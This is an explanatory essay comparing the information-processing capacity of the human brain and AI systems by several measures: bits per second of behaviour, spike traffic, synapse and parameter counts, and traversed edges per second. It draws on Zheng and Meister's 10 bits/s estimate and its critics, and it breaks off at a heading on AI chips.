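# Comparing the information-processing capacity of AI systems and the human brain

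## The quantities that brain and AI comparisons use

To compare the information-processing capacity of an AI system and the human brain, people estimate a number for each and see which is larger. They have done this for decades, usually to judge how close machines are to doing what brains do. In these comparisons, "capacity" can refer to at least five quantities, and a system can be far ahead of the brain on one and far behind on another.

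Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, thinks of capacity as speed of communication. In an August 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he said that if an AI communicates at terabits (trillions of bits) per second, talking to a person who communicates at bits per second would be like talking to a tree. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, counted connections instead. According to Fortune (2023), he compared 100 trillion connections in a brain with 500 billion to a trillion in the technology behind ChatGPT, which gives the brain at least 100 times as many. Hinton also said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human. This claim came with no unit or method for measuring knowledge, so it is hard to compare with the count of connections.

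Others compare computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his early essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, proposed estimating the brain's computational capacity and then extrapolating processor speeds, which on his reading of Moore's law double every eighteen months. The mathematician Ernesto Mordecki (2026), in *Hostages*, also compares learning, using the number of words a model trains on and the number a person encounters by adulthood. Some comparisons name no quantity. When a 2025 news report suggested that Meta planned an AI "more powerful than the human brain", the neuroscience writer Dean Burnett (2025), in *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, objected that anything can be more powerful than anything else if nobody cares about the specifics.

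With the specifics filled in, the claims sort into five kinds.

| Quantity | Usual unit | In a person | In an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural throughput | bits per second | what someone perceives, decides or does in a task | what a model takes in and puts out |
| Internal signal traffic | bits per second, or connections traversed per second | spikes passing between neurons | data moving within and between chips |
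| Storage | bits | chiefly the strengths of synapses | parameters |
| Operations per second | FLOP/s | arithmetic that would be enough to do what the brain does | arithmetic that the chips perform |
| Learning | words, tokens or bits of data; total FLOP | experience over a lifetime | training data and training compute |

A surplus of one of these quantities does not make up for a shortage of another. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, concentrates on operations per second, but he warns that arithmetic units sit idle if the machine cannot store the data they need or deliver it in time. He mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store all its synaptic strengths. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated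 the simulated anatomy at every time step. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) is a benchmark for how fast a computer moves data internally, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applies it to brains as well as supercomputers.

### Bits, entropy and information

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) illustrates this with the game Twenty Questions. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the remaining candidates, so its answer provides one bit. Twenty answers provide twenty bits, enough to identify one item among 2²⁰, or about a million.

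Possibilities are seldom equally likely, and entropy takes account of that. It is the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome, given how likely each outcome is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of an outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. For a fair coin, both probabilities are ½, log₂ ½ is −1, and H is ½ + ½ = 1 bit. If a coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, heads is expected and carries only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, while tails carries log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss, so a good code could record a thousand tosses of this coin in roughly 470 binary digits.

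English text, like the biased coin, is partly predictable. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent of one another, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. But a reader can guess much of what comes next, and Zheng and Meister, citing Claude Shannon, put the entropy of English at about 1 bit per character. Calculating a typist's output from the number of letter keys therefore overstates it almost fivefold.

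"Bit" is also the unit of digital storage, and a file can take up many more bits of storage than it contains bits of information. A file of a million zeros takes up a million bits on a disk, but it contains little information because a short sentence can describe it completely.

Real signals also vary in ways that carry no message. A typist hits the same key a little harder one time and a little softer the next, and Zheng and Meister ignore the difference because it does not matter to the task. Mutual information is the formal way of subtracting such noise:

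I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

X is the input and Y is the output. H(Y) is the total entropy of the output, including both signal and noise, while H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains when the input stays the same, which is the noise. Suppose that over a whole experiment a neuron responds with 0, 1, 2 or 3 spikes equally often, so its output has 2 bits of entropy. If a dark image always produces 0 or 1 spikes, at random, and a bright image always produces 2 or 3, then one bit is noise and the other is information about whether the image is dark or bright. For real neurons, experimenters estimate the noise by repeating one stimulus many times and measuring how much the response varies. They subtract the noise entropy from the total entropy, then divide by the time taken to get an information rate in bits per second.

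The subtraction depends on knowing what counts as signal. This is easy for typing, because there is a correct text. Zheng and Meister concede that an information rate would be hard even to define for dancing or dreaming.

A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can deliver information when the sender makes the best possible use of it. The actual rate can be far lower. A home connection with a capacity of 100 megabits per second still has that capacity at night, when it carries almost no data. Similarly, a storage device's capacity is the most it can hold, which may be more than it currently holds.

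Many large AI models have a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the network at each step. According to TecnoAndroid's *Kimi K3 da 2.800 miliardi*, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses about 95 billion of them in any one pass. Either number is a fair measure of the model's size, but they differ by a factor of about 25.

### Neurons and synapses, parameters and tokens

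A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It gathers input from other cells, and when their combined effect pushes the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along a fibre towards other neurons. Some neurons don't spike. The light-sensitive cells of the eye, for example, vary their voltage continuously. A synapse is a connection through which one neuron influences another. A spike arriving at a synapse makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect depends on the strength of the synapse, which can change with learning.

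The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a figure from work that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues published in 2009. Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons* explains that they turned brain tissue into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei, attached a dye that makes the nuclei of neurons glow green, counted the green ones in small samples under a microscope, and scaled up. BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements, lists the result as 86.1 billion, give or take 8.1 billion. The older round figure of 100 billion, which Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalls in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, is still in use. The newer count is based on the brains of only four men, but an error of 10 or 20 percent hardly matters for comparisons that range over powers of ten. It matters more that about 80 percent of the neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the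 back of the brain with a tenth of its mass, so a bare count of neurons is mostly a count of the cerebellum.

The number of synapses is far less certain. Mordecki gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, or roughly 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. Hinton's figure of 100 trillion is at the bottom of that range, and the physicist Surya Ganguli (2026) uses the same figure in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*. Any estimate that multiplies by the number of synapses has this tenfold uncertainty. The brain uses about 20 watts of power.

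An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. In a typical design, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Nearly all of the network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, are weights. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which average a few characters each in English.

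A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two floating-point numbers, which are numbers in a form like scientific notation. Multiplying an input by a weight and adding the product to a running total takes two FLOP. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. The similar names cause confusion, but FLOP relates to FLOP/s as kilometres relate to kilometres per hour. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, and can be much larger than the compute needed to use the finished model once. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

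People often liken a parameter to a synapse, and the two do resemble each other. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the resemblance to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that networks of such devices could perform simple calculations. Modern networks still consist of units joined by connections. In both brains and these networks, the connections far outnumber the units, and learning works largely by changing the connections' strength. The number of parameters is therefore the obvious candidate for a machine counterpart to the number of synapses.

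The comparison between synapses and parameters omits several differences. Ganguli stresses that synapses sometimes fail and that neurons work in milliseconds, while graphics chips work in nanoseconds. Digital circuits use energy to make every step fast and reliable, which biology mostly does not do. Synapses also keep changing while the brain is in use, whereas a standard language model's parameters stay fixed while it answers. In remarks that the software company Workday published, Hinton said such models lack "fast weights", rapid temporary changes in connection strength that store information. A synapse also sits in one place between two particular cells, while a language model applies the same parameters to every token in a passage, so one parameter can do the work of many connections.

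Reuters' *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* (2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose parameter counts for their leading models, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI puts its Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. Mordecki's range for the largest current networks, 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, is therefore already too low. Reuters adds that people use the count as a rough measure of scale, "though not necessarily capability".

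### What goes into the ratio

Whatever the quantity, the comparison takes the same form:

ratio = figure for the AI system ÷ figure for the brain

If the machine's figure divided by the brain's is above 1, the machine is ahead. Nearly all errors in this ratio come from the two figures rather than the division. A reader can find most of them by checking whether the units are the same, whether each figure is a bound or a measurement, and what counts as one system.

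In his interview, Musk mixed tokens with bits. He argued that a person averages less than one bit per second because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. That follows only if a token carries one bit, but at about one bit per character it carries several. He also averaged over 24 hours, including sleep, while Zheng and Meister's figure of about 10 bits per second describes people in the middle of a task. The terabits on the machine's side seem to be binary digits sent down a line, which may be as redundant as that file of zeros. Mordecki also mixes units, counting a model's training text in "words or tokens" and a person's in words, but this matters little because a token is only somewhat shorter than a word and the gap he describes spans several powers of ten.

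Many brain figures are bounds, or estimates of what would suffice, rather than measurements. Zheng and Meister's number for the optic nerve is an upper bound, because it assumes stimuli strong enough to drive the fibres unusually hard. Carlsmith's central estimate is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He does not claim that the brain performs that many operations, and he notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary. A machine that exceeds an upper bound on the brain's figure has exceeded the brain on that quantity, but one that exceeds only a lower bound may not have. On the AI side, the usual mistake is to take a chip's peak rate from its specification sheet and divide it by what a brain actually does, which inflates the ratio because the peak rate is a capacity.

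A brain has a clear physical boundary, but the boundary of an AI system is a choice, since one can count a chip, one running copy of a model, or a whole data centre. Live Science's *Computing architecture could make a million AI chips work as one* reports that in September 2026 Huawei announced an architecture that could one day join up to a million chips into a single computer. Huawei's claim relies on faster links between racks, so whether a million chips count as one machine or a million depends on how well they exchange data. Counting copies of a model raises a similar problem. In an interview excerpted on CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton describes many copies of one model that each learn from different data and then average their changes. A thousand copies perform a thousand times as many operations per second as one, but they store no more than one because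 they all hold the same parameters.

A comparison must also define what counts as the human side. Bostrom does not count the scientific community as an intellect, even though it can do things that no individual can, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it. Comparisons of learning must also specify when the learning starts. At a panel of CBMM, a research centre at MIT, Hinton complained that people used to compare what an MIT undergraduate learns from a little data with what a blank network learns from the same amount, although the undergraduate has already been learning for some twenty years. He said that when a trained language model is compared with the same student on a new task, there is "not nearly so much difference".

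## How many bits per second people act on, and how fast AI systems read and write

People score lowest on behavioural throughput. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), estimated it in a December 2024 paper in the journal *Neuron*. They took results, mostly other people's, from nearly a century of laboratory experiments and competition records and converted them to bits per second. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the usual range as 5 to 20 bits/s, with an average of about 10.

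The method for calculating bits per second is similar for each task. Researchers take the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers the task could have required, adjust for some answers being more likely than others, and divide by the time taken.

### Typists, cubers and card memorisers

An advanced typist copying a manuscript manages 120 words a minute. With five characters to a word and 1 bit per character, that gives:

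2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Most people type more slowly. The 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024). By the same arithmetic, that is a little over 4 bits/s. Typists also rely on English being predictable, and they slow down sharply when they copy random characters.

Perhaps the fingers are the bottleneck, and the mind behind them runs faster. To test this, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Tommy Cherry's 2023 record was 12.78 seconds, of which he spent about 5.5 on inspection. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, which is roughly 2⁶⁵. (The paper prints 10¹⁶, but its 65 bits fit only the larger number.) So the rate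 during inspection was:

65 bits ÷ 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s

Expert cubers spend about as much time looking at the cube as solving it, whereas solving should take much longer if muscles set the limit. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister used this match between perception and movement to argue that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck. The 11.8 bits/s reflects memorization as well as perception, because the cuber has to do both in those 5.5 seconds.

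Memory competitions show whether having to remember information changes the rate. In Speed Cards, contestants study a shuffled deck and begin to recall its order five minutes after first seeing it. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶, so its order carries about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder studied a deck in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits/s. In 5 Minute Binary, contestants memorise pages of ones and zeros. The record is 1,467 correct digits at one bit each, or 4.9 bits/s over the 300 seconds. The card rate is more than three times as high, probably in part because nobody can sustain it for five minutes.

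### The spread, and the entropy behind it

Ten bits per second is a round number for a fairly wide range. These are the rates that Zheng and Meister list:

| Activity | Bits per second |
| --- | --- |
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Tetris, top players | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| StarCraft, professional player | 10 |
| Fast aimed arm movements | 10–12 |
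| Blindfolded cubing, inspection | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Estimates for reading, speaking and recognising objects are three to five times higher than the headline figure. Zheng and Meister say that many of their numbers are rough, probably accurate to within a factor of two, and that this hardly matters when the effect they want to explain is many millions of times larger. This imprecision matters more when comparing a typist with a machine that is perhaps forty times faster.

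Several entries also look less reliable when recalculated. For StarCraft, a strategy video game, the table lists 10 bits/s, but a champion performs 1,000 actions a minute at 1 bit each according to the paper's appendix, which gives 16.7 bits/s. The Tetris figure of 7 bits/s also seems to be wrong. A piece can land in at most 36 ways, and log₂ 36 is about 5.2 bits, so three or four pieces a second would give 16 to 21 bits/s. Getting 7 requires multiplying 36 by the number of pieces per second before taking the logarithm. Even the corrected figure is an upper bound, because it treats every placement as equally likely when most would be bad moves.

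The reading figure assumes that the eye rests on each spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters, which makes 28 to 45 characters a second. But according to the same passage, speed readers triple their rate to reach 700 words a minute. That implies an ordinary rate of only about 19 characters a second, so ordinary reading may be nearer 20 bits/s.

The estimate for object recognition comes from a 1956 experiment in which 50 people saw 16 line drawings at once for half a second. Most could name two. If each drawing shows one of about 1,000 easily pictured nouns, each name carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits/s. This calculation counts only the time the drawings were on screen. Including any time the viewers needed afterwards to work out what they had seen would give a lower rate.

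For language, everything depends on how predictable one takes the words to be. At 4.7 bits per letter instead of 1, the typist would be producing 47 bits/s. Speech shows this well because two research groups have measured it with different assumptions. The 39 bits/s in the table comes from recordings in 17 languages and leaves out much of the redundancy that context creates. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, put the context back in. They took a large set of recorded English conversations and had a language model estimate the probability of each word given the previous 128 tokens, which is over half a minute of talk. The information in a word w that follows a context C is then:

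−log₂ p(w|C)

"Protein" is a rare word, but it carries few bits after "people should eat more fish because it provides healthy", since a listener half expects it. Across nearly 55,000 uninterrupted runs of twelve words, conversation averaged 4.04 bits per word and 13.2 bits/s, a third of the earlier estimate. More than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit.

The 13 bits/s estimate depends on who is predicting the speech. The true rate is lower if people predict each other better than the model did, for instance because they can see each other's gestures, and higher for an inattentive listener who predicts worse than the model. Bergey and DeDeo also stress that their figure is an average for casual talk, not a ceiling on speech. Taking context into account still moves speech from the top of the table to the middle, which supports the claim that most human tasks cluster near 10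 bits/s.

### What the senses deliver

Information reaches the senses far faster. Zheng and Meister start with the cones, the light-sensitive cells that do nearly all the work of everyday vision. A cone's voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts with noise of about 1 millivolt, so the signal can be about 100 times as large as the noise. It can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, multiplies the bandwidth by the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. That ratio is one of power, so the 100 appears squared:

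20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits/s per cone

One eye has about 6 million cones, which together produce 1.6 billion bits per second. The retina compresses this before sending it down the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Strong stimuli can drive these fibres at an average of 50 spikes a second. At about 2 bits per spike, the nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second.

Zheng and Meister divide the sensory rate, rounded to a gigabit per second, by the behavioural rate and call the result the sifting number:

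10⁹ bits/s ÷ 10 bits/s = 10⁸

Meister calls it the largest unexplained number in brain science. An even larger number also circulates, because Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* quotes him on "the trillion" bits that the senses take in, which is a thousand times the paper's figure. Nothing in the paper's calculation supports a trillion.

The ratio of 10⁸ is probably too high for ordinary life. It comes from multiplying one cone's capacity by 6 million, which assumes that every cone carries different information. In a real scene, neighbouring cones mostly receive similar light, so much of the 1.6 gigabits would be redundant. Starting from the optic nerve instead gives a ratio of at most 10⁷.

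Some AI systems also take in far more information than they put out. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an image-recognition network that takes in a picture of 1.2 million bits and picks one of 1,000 labels, or 10 bits. Recognition consists mostly of discarding detail. Zheng and Meister are more puzzled by why people do so little at once. The ear handles many frequencies in parallel, yet a guest at a party can follow only one conversation, and chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time. Meister tentatively suggested to The Transmitter that much of the brain's machinery may serve to switch rapidly between different sets of 10 bits, as when a driver looks from the mirror to the speedometer and back.

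### Objections to the 10 bits

Zheng and Meister doubt that some people can remember whole scenes or pages at a glance, because such people would win memory competitions, and they don't. The artist Stephen Wiltshire draws detailed cityscapes after a single helicopter flight. If he gets 1,000 buildings right after 45 minutes in the air, each in one of 1,000 styles, he has taken in about 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits/s. A 1970 report is harder to dismiss. It described a person who could look at a pattern of 100 × 100 random dots for two minutes and, on another day, mentally fuse it with a second pattern to see a shape in depth, which would require nearly 100 bits/s. Zheng and Meister doubt the report because no supporting study has appeared since, but they add that even a tenfold exception would leave their puzzle unsolved.

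Another objection is that people seem to see sharp, colourful detail everywhere when they glance at a room, which Zheng and Meister call an illusion. Detail and colour vision fall off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, and people don't notice because wherever they look next is sharp. Readers can test this by staring at one letter in this line and trying to name the letters on either side without moving their eyes. This fall-off is good evidence about what people can report, but weaker evidence about what the brain processes without their reporting it. Such processing includes visual experience that adjusts the brain's wiring, to which Zheng and Meister attribute only a few bits.

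Movement is the most serious problem for the estimate. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the count omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. In 2025 he and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second".

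How much more is hard to say. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the subject, offers a calculation. It takes 14 groups of joints, allows ten positions for each, and samples them ten times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

This describes posture rather than measuring control. A knee is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second ago, so each sample adds much less than log₂ 10, or 3.3, new bits. Some of those bits describe harmless sway, which Zheng and Meister's method would class as noise. But ten positions per joint is coarse, and the company counts more than 200 independent ways the body can move.

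The closest available measurement is from flies. Zheng and Meister reanalysed recordings of a tethered fly automatically trying to turn with a rotating scene, and found that this one dimension of movement carried 0.62 bits/s. If each of a person's roughly 200 dimensions of movement carried as much, the total would be about 120 bits/s. This figure is a guess extrapolated from an insect, and joints rarely move independently, but it suggests that accounting for Sauerbrei's objection could raise the estimate for people by a factor of ten or more.

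Even if behaviour amounted to 465 bits/s, the sifting number would still be large, at about two million. But the figure of 10 bits/s describes only the rate at which people make deliberate choices in a task. Whether to count balance as well depends on the comparison. Balance hardly matters for a person at a keyboard, but it is most of the task for a gymnast or a robot that has to walk.

### Would a brain implant raise the rate?

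Musk founded Neuralink partly because he believed that people think much faster than their fingers can express. Zheng and Meister call this belief the Musk illusion. A person could have any of about a thousand different thoughts in the next second, which feels like having them all at once, but thoughts come one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits/s, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

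Implants have so far been slower than healthy hands and voices. One that decodes imagined handwriting reached 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits/s. Another decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the typist's rate. Devices that need no surgery do worse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested one such brain–computer interface (BCI). People using it pointed at targets at 0.3 to 0.5 bits/s, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 bits/s with an ordinary mouse. These results depend as much on today's equipment as on the brain, so they don't show whether a much better implant would hit the same limit.

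In the July preprint *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) reviews existing work on that question and reports no new measurements. He separates how much neural data an interface can record, how many distinct brain states a decoder can extract from it, and how fast a person can choose and confirm what to express. More electrodes directly increase the amount of data, but they may not make expression much faster, because a decoder that picks up a half-formed word still has to determine whether the user means to say it. Jiang therefore expects real early gains, especially for people with paralysis, and diminishing returns after that.

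Jiang also identifies a gap in the case for a fixed limit. The existing rates all come from people who perceived and acted through ordinary bodies, so they don't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. Cubing and card memorising narrow the gap because intake is timed separately, but the experimenter can tell what people took in only from what they later do with their hands or say. Jiang treats the speed of any such stream as an open empirical question, which seems right.

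### A language model in the same units

A language model's speed depends on its size, the chips it runs on and how many users share them. Suppose that it writes 100 tokens a second in one conversation. This is a round number for illustration and not a measurement of any particular system. With four characters to a token, and English at 1 bit per character as for the typist:

100 tokens/s × 4 characters/token × 1 bit/character = 400 bits/s

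That is 40 times the typist's rate. A model would match the typist at 2.5 tokens a second, and the highest human figure in the table at 12.5 tokens a second.

Models generally read faster than they write. A model has to produce each token before it can compute the next, but the tokens in a prompt are already available, so the hardware can process many in parallel. At 4 bits per token, a system that read 5,000 tokens a second would take in text at 20,000 bits/s, several hundred times the rate of a human reader. A data centre can also hold many conversations at once. A thousand conversations at 400 bits/s each total 400,000 bits/s, although no single user gets more than 400 bits/s. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, the gap between their senses and their behaviour would be smaller.

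These figures assume that every bit of output counts, which is often false. A random-number generator that emits a million fair binary digits a second has an output entropy of a million bits per second, far above any human figure. But its output is unrelated to any question asked, so knowing the question doesn't reduce uncertainty about the output. All of the entropy is therefore noise, and the information rate is zero.

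A language model run without randomness is the opposite case. If it always picks the most probable next token, the same prompt always gives the same text (apart from small numerical differences between runs). All variation in the output then comes from the prompts rather than from noise, and the output cannot carry more information about the task than the prompt did. Suppose a user types a 20-word request, about 100 bits, and the model writes a 10,000-word essay at 100 tokens a second. This takes roughly 125 seconds, so the rate relative to the request is 0.8 bits/s, which is less than the typist's. If the same model, doing the same computation at the same speed, instead corrects the spelling of a 10,000-word manuscript, nearly every word of the output depends on the input, and the rate is about 400 bits/s.

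A reader can still learn a great deal from the essay. Its content comes mainly from the model's parameters, which are the same for every request and so add nothing to the mutual information between prompt and answer. A reader who doesn't already know that content may get thousands of bits from the text, but someone who could regenerate it from a copy of the model and the prompt would get none. Switching randomness on makes the output vary from run to run, but for a task with one right answer this variation is noise, like the force of a typist's keystrokes.

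The comparison is fairest for tasks such as copying, correcting or translating, where the person and the model start from the same input and a judge can mark the result. On these tasks, a model writing 100 tokens a second, or 400 bits/s, is tens of times faster than a person. If we count everything the body does, including balance, the model falls slightly below Paradromics' inflated figure of 465 bits/s for a person, so which one is ahead depends on what we include.

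Machines passed 10 bits/s long ago. Dial-up modems reached about 50,000 bits/s, though they only relayed data. Game-playing programs choose their own actions, and Zheng and Meister, citing work from 2017, write that these programs must be slowed to a human rate of action before they may play against people in StarCraft tournaments.

### From faster to better

Zheng and Meister's own evidence doesn't support their claim that machines will excel at any task people now perform "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". If throughput were what held machines back, they should have outdone people at everything soon after passing 10 bits/s. Instead, they spent decades far above that rate while failing at tasks a child can do. The throttling in StarCraft makes sense only because speed is different from quality of play, so equalizing speed leaves a contest over who makes better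 decisions.

A count of bits measures how many options a choice rules out, but not how good the choice is. Picking one of 32 legal moves in a chess position takes at most 5 bits, whether the player is a beginner or a grandmaster. The count also leaves out the work behind the choice. Bergey and DeDeo make this point about speech. A teacher about to tell a student that the grade is an F may hesitate and double-check because a mistake would be serious, even though the word is almost certain and carries hardly any information.

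Zheng and Meister's driving example works against their claim that debating whether autonomous cars will reach human level is already quaint. Their reason is that roads and junctions suit creatures that process 10 bits/s. If that rate is enough for today's roads, a car that can act on thousands of bits per second has little use for the extra capacity there. Its difficulty is extracting the right 10 bits each second from its cameras, and they say nobody can yet explain how the brain does this.

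More computing power can improve the choices as well as speed them up, because it lets developers train larger models on more data. The prediction may therefore turn out to be right. But the support for it would have to come from evidence of how much training compute and data improve models, since a machine's lead in bits per second adds very little.

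## Signal traffic inside the brain and inside AI chips

A typist produces 10 bits per second, but the neurons in the typist's brain exchange signals at a far higher rate. Nobody can record all of these neurons at once, so estimates of the total rate scale up from the information carried by one spike.

### How much information a spike carries

A neuron's spikes are all alike, so any information they carry has to be in their timing. In *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, Strong, Koberle and colleagues measured this information for H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system that responds to horizontal motion. They recorded H1's spikes while a fly was held still in front of a screen showing vertical stripes that jittered left and right at random.

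They cut the recording into slots of 3 milliseconds. Each slot either contains a spike or doesn't, which turns the recording into a string of ones and zeros, and they grouped these into short "words" of, say, ten slots. How often each word turned up over a long and varied stimulus gave them the total entropy, 157 bits/s. Next they showed the fly the same sequence of movements many times and compared the words that H1 produced at the same moment in each showing. The noise entropy came to about 79 bits/s, which leaves the information rate:

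157 bits/s − 79 bits/s = 78 bits/s

Dividing by the number of spikes per second gives about 1.8 bits per spike.

A spike can carry more than one bit because it can occur in any of many time slots. H1 fired about 40 times a second, and there were 333 slots a second, so roughly 12 percent of them contained a spike. At that rate, the entropy formula gives at most 0.53 bits per slot, which is about 176 bits/s, or 4.4 bits per spike. H1's actual entropy was a little lower, and half of it was noise.

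The answer also depends on how finely the experimenter times the spikes. When Strong and colleagues shortened the time slots from 800 milliseconds to 2 milliseconds, the entropy rose about fortyfold, and the information rose roughly in proportion.

Zheng and Meister use a round figure of 2 bits per spike, which they say holds across many species and firing rates. Strong and colleagues got about the same from recordings of monkey visual cortex. But many published values are closer to 1 bit, and the estimate can depend heavily on the stimulus. In the frog's auditory nerve, a spike carried at least 1.4 bits when the sound was plain noise and at least 7.8 bits when it resembled frog calls. McDonnell, Ikeda and Manton (2011), in *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience*, warn that applying the formulae without understanding their assumptions can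 lead to wrong conclusions. One such assumption is that the laboratory stimulus resembles what the neuron normally encounters.

### From one neuron to the whole brain

For the average firing rate, Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired computing, uses 0.7 spikes per second. The whole-brain total is then:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 0.7 spikes/s × 2 bits/spike ≈ 1.2 × 10¹¹ bits/s

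That is 120 gigabits, or 15 gigabytes, per second. The firing rate is uncertain. Zheng and Meister put it at a few spikes per second in the mammalian cortex, so a single neuron transmits about 10 bits/s, as much as a whole person's behaviour. If all 86 billion neurons transmitted at that rate, the total would be 8.6 × 10¹¹ bits/s.

The figure of 2 bits per spike might also be too low for neurons that fire rarely, since each spike falls in one of many more possible time slots. At 0.7 spikes per second and 3-millisecond slots, the entropy formula allows up to about 10 bits per spike. Without noise, the total would be at most about 6 × 10¹¹ bits/s. Finer timing would raise this limit only slowly, because halving the slot length adds about one bit per spike.

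A much bigger difference comes from deciding where to count. A spike reaches thousands of synapses, and one can count it at each of them:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.7 spikes/s = 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ arrivals per second

If the firing rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the range widens to between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵. For the same brain activity, counting spike arrivals at synapses instead of spikes multiplies the total by the number of synapses per neuron, roughly 1,200 to 12,000.

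It is legitimate to count a spike either once or at every synapse it reaches. If a broadcaster sends one film to a thousand homes, the network delivers a thousand films' worth of data but only one film's worth of information. Unlike the film, a spike affects each receiving neuron differently, because every synapse has its own strength. A computer imitating the brain spike by spike would have to look up a strength for every arrival, so each arrival adds to its work even though it contains no new message.

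### Traversed edges per second

AI Impacts counts arrivals, in order to compare brains with supercomputers on the TEPS benchmark. In the benchmark, a computer stores a huge random network of nodes and links, then searches outwards from a starting node. Its score is the number of links it follows per second. A brain cannot run this test, but AI Impacts treats neurons as nodes, synapses as links, and each spike arriving at a synapse as one link followed:

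1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–2 spikes/s = 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

Most of the spread comes from the firing rate, which varies twentyfold in this calculation while the number of synapses varies less than twofold.

The supercomputer in the comparison is Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which held the record in November 2014 with nearly 2.4 × 10¹³ TEPS. That was above the low end of the brain's range and about 1/27 of the high end. The supercomputer figure is now almost twelve years out of date, but the brain estimate is still usable because it depends only on synapse counts and firing rates.

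AI Impacts notes that the estimate leaves out signals within a neuron and assumes that synapses are active as often, on average, as neurons fire. If neurons with many synapses fire more than others, the true total is higher. A node in the benchmark has about 32 links, whereas AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting both incoming and outgoing ones. It expects this difference to matter little because search time depends mainly on the total number of links. A spike might also convey more information than a computer does when it follows a link, though one of the page's authors expected the difference to be less than a factor of two.

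AI Impacts interprets its figure as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain at the level of connections and firing. A program that did the same tasks in some other way might need less. Carlsmith briefly considers using the brain's communication bandwidth as evidence about its computing power, but says he has not vetted the resulting estimates.

### What an AI chip moves

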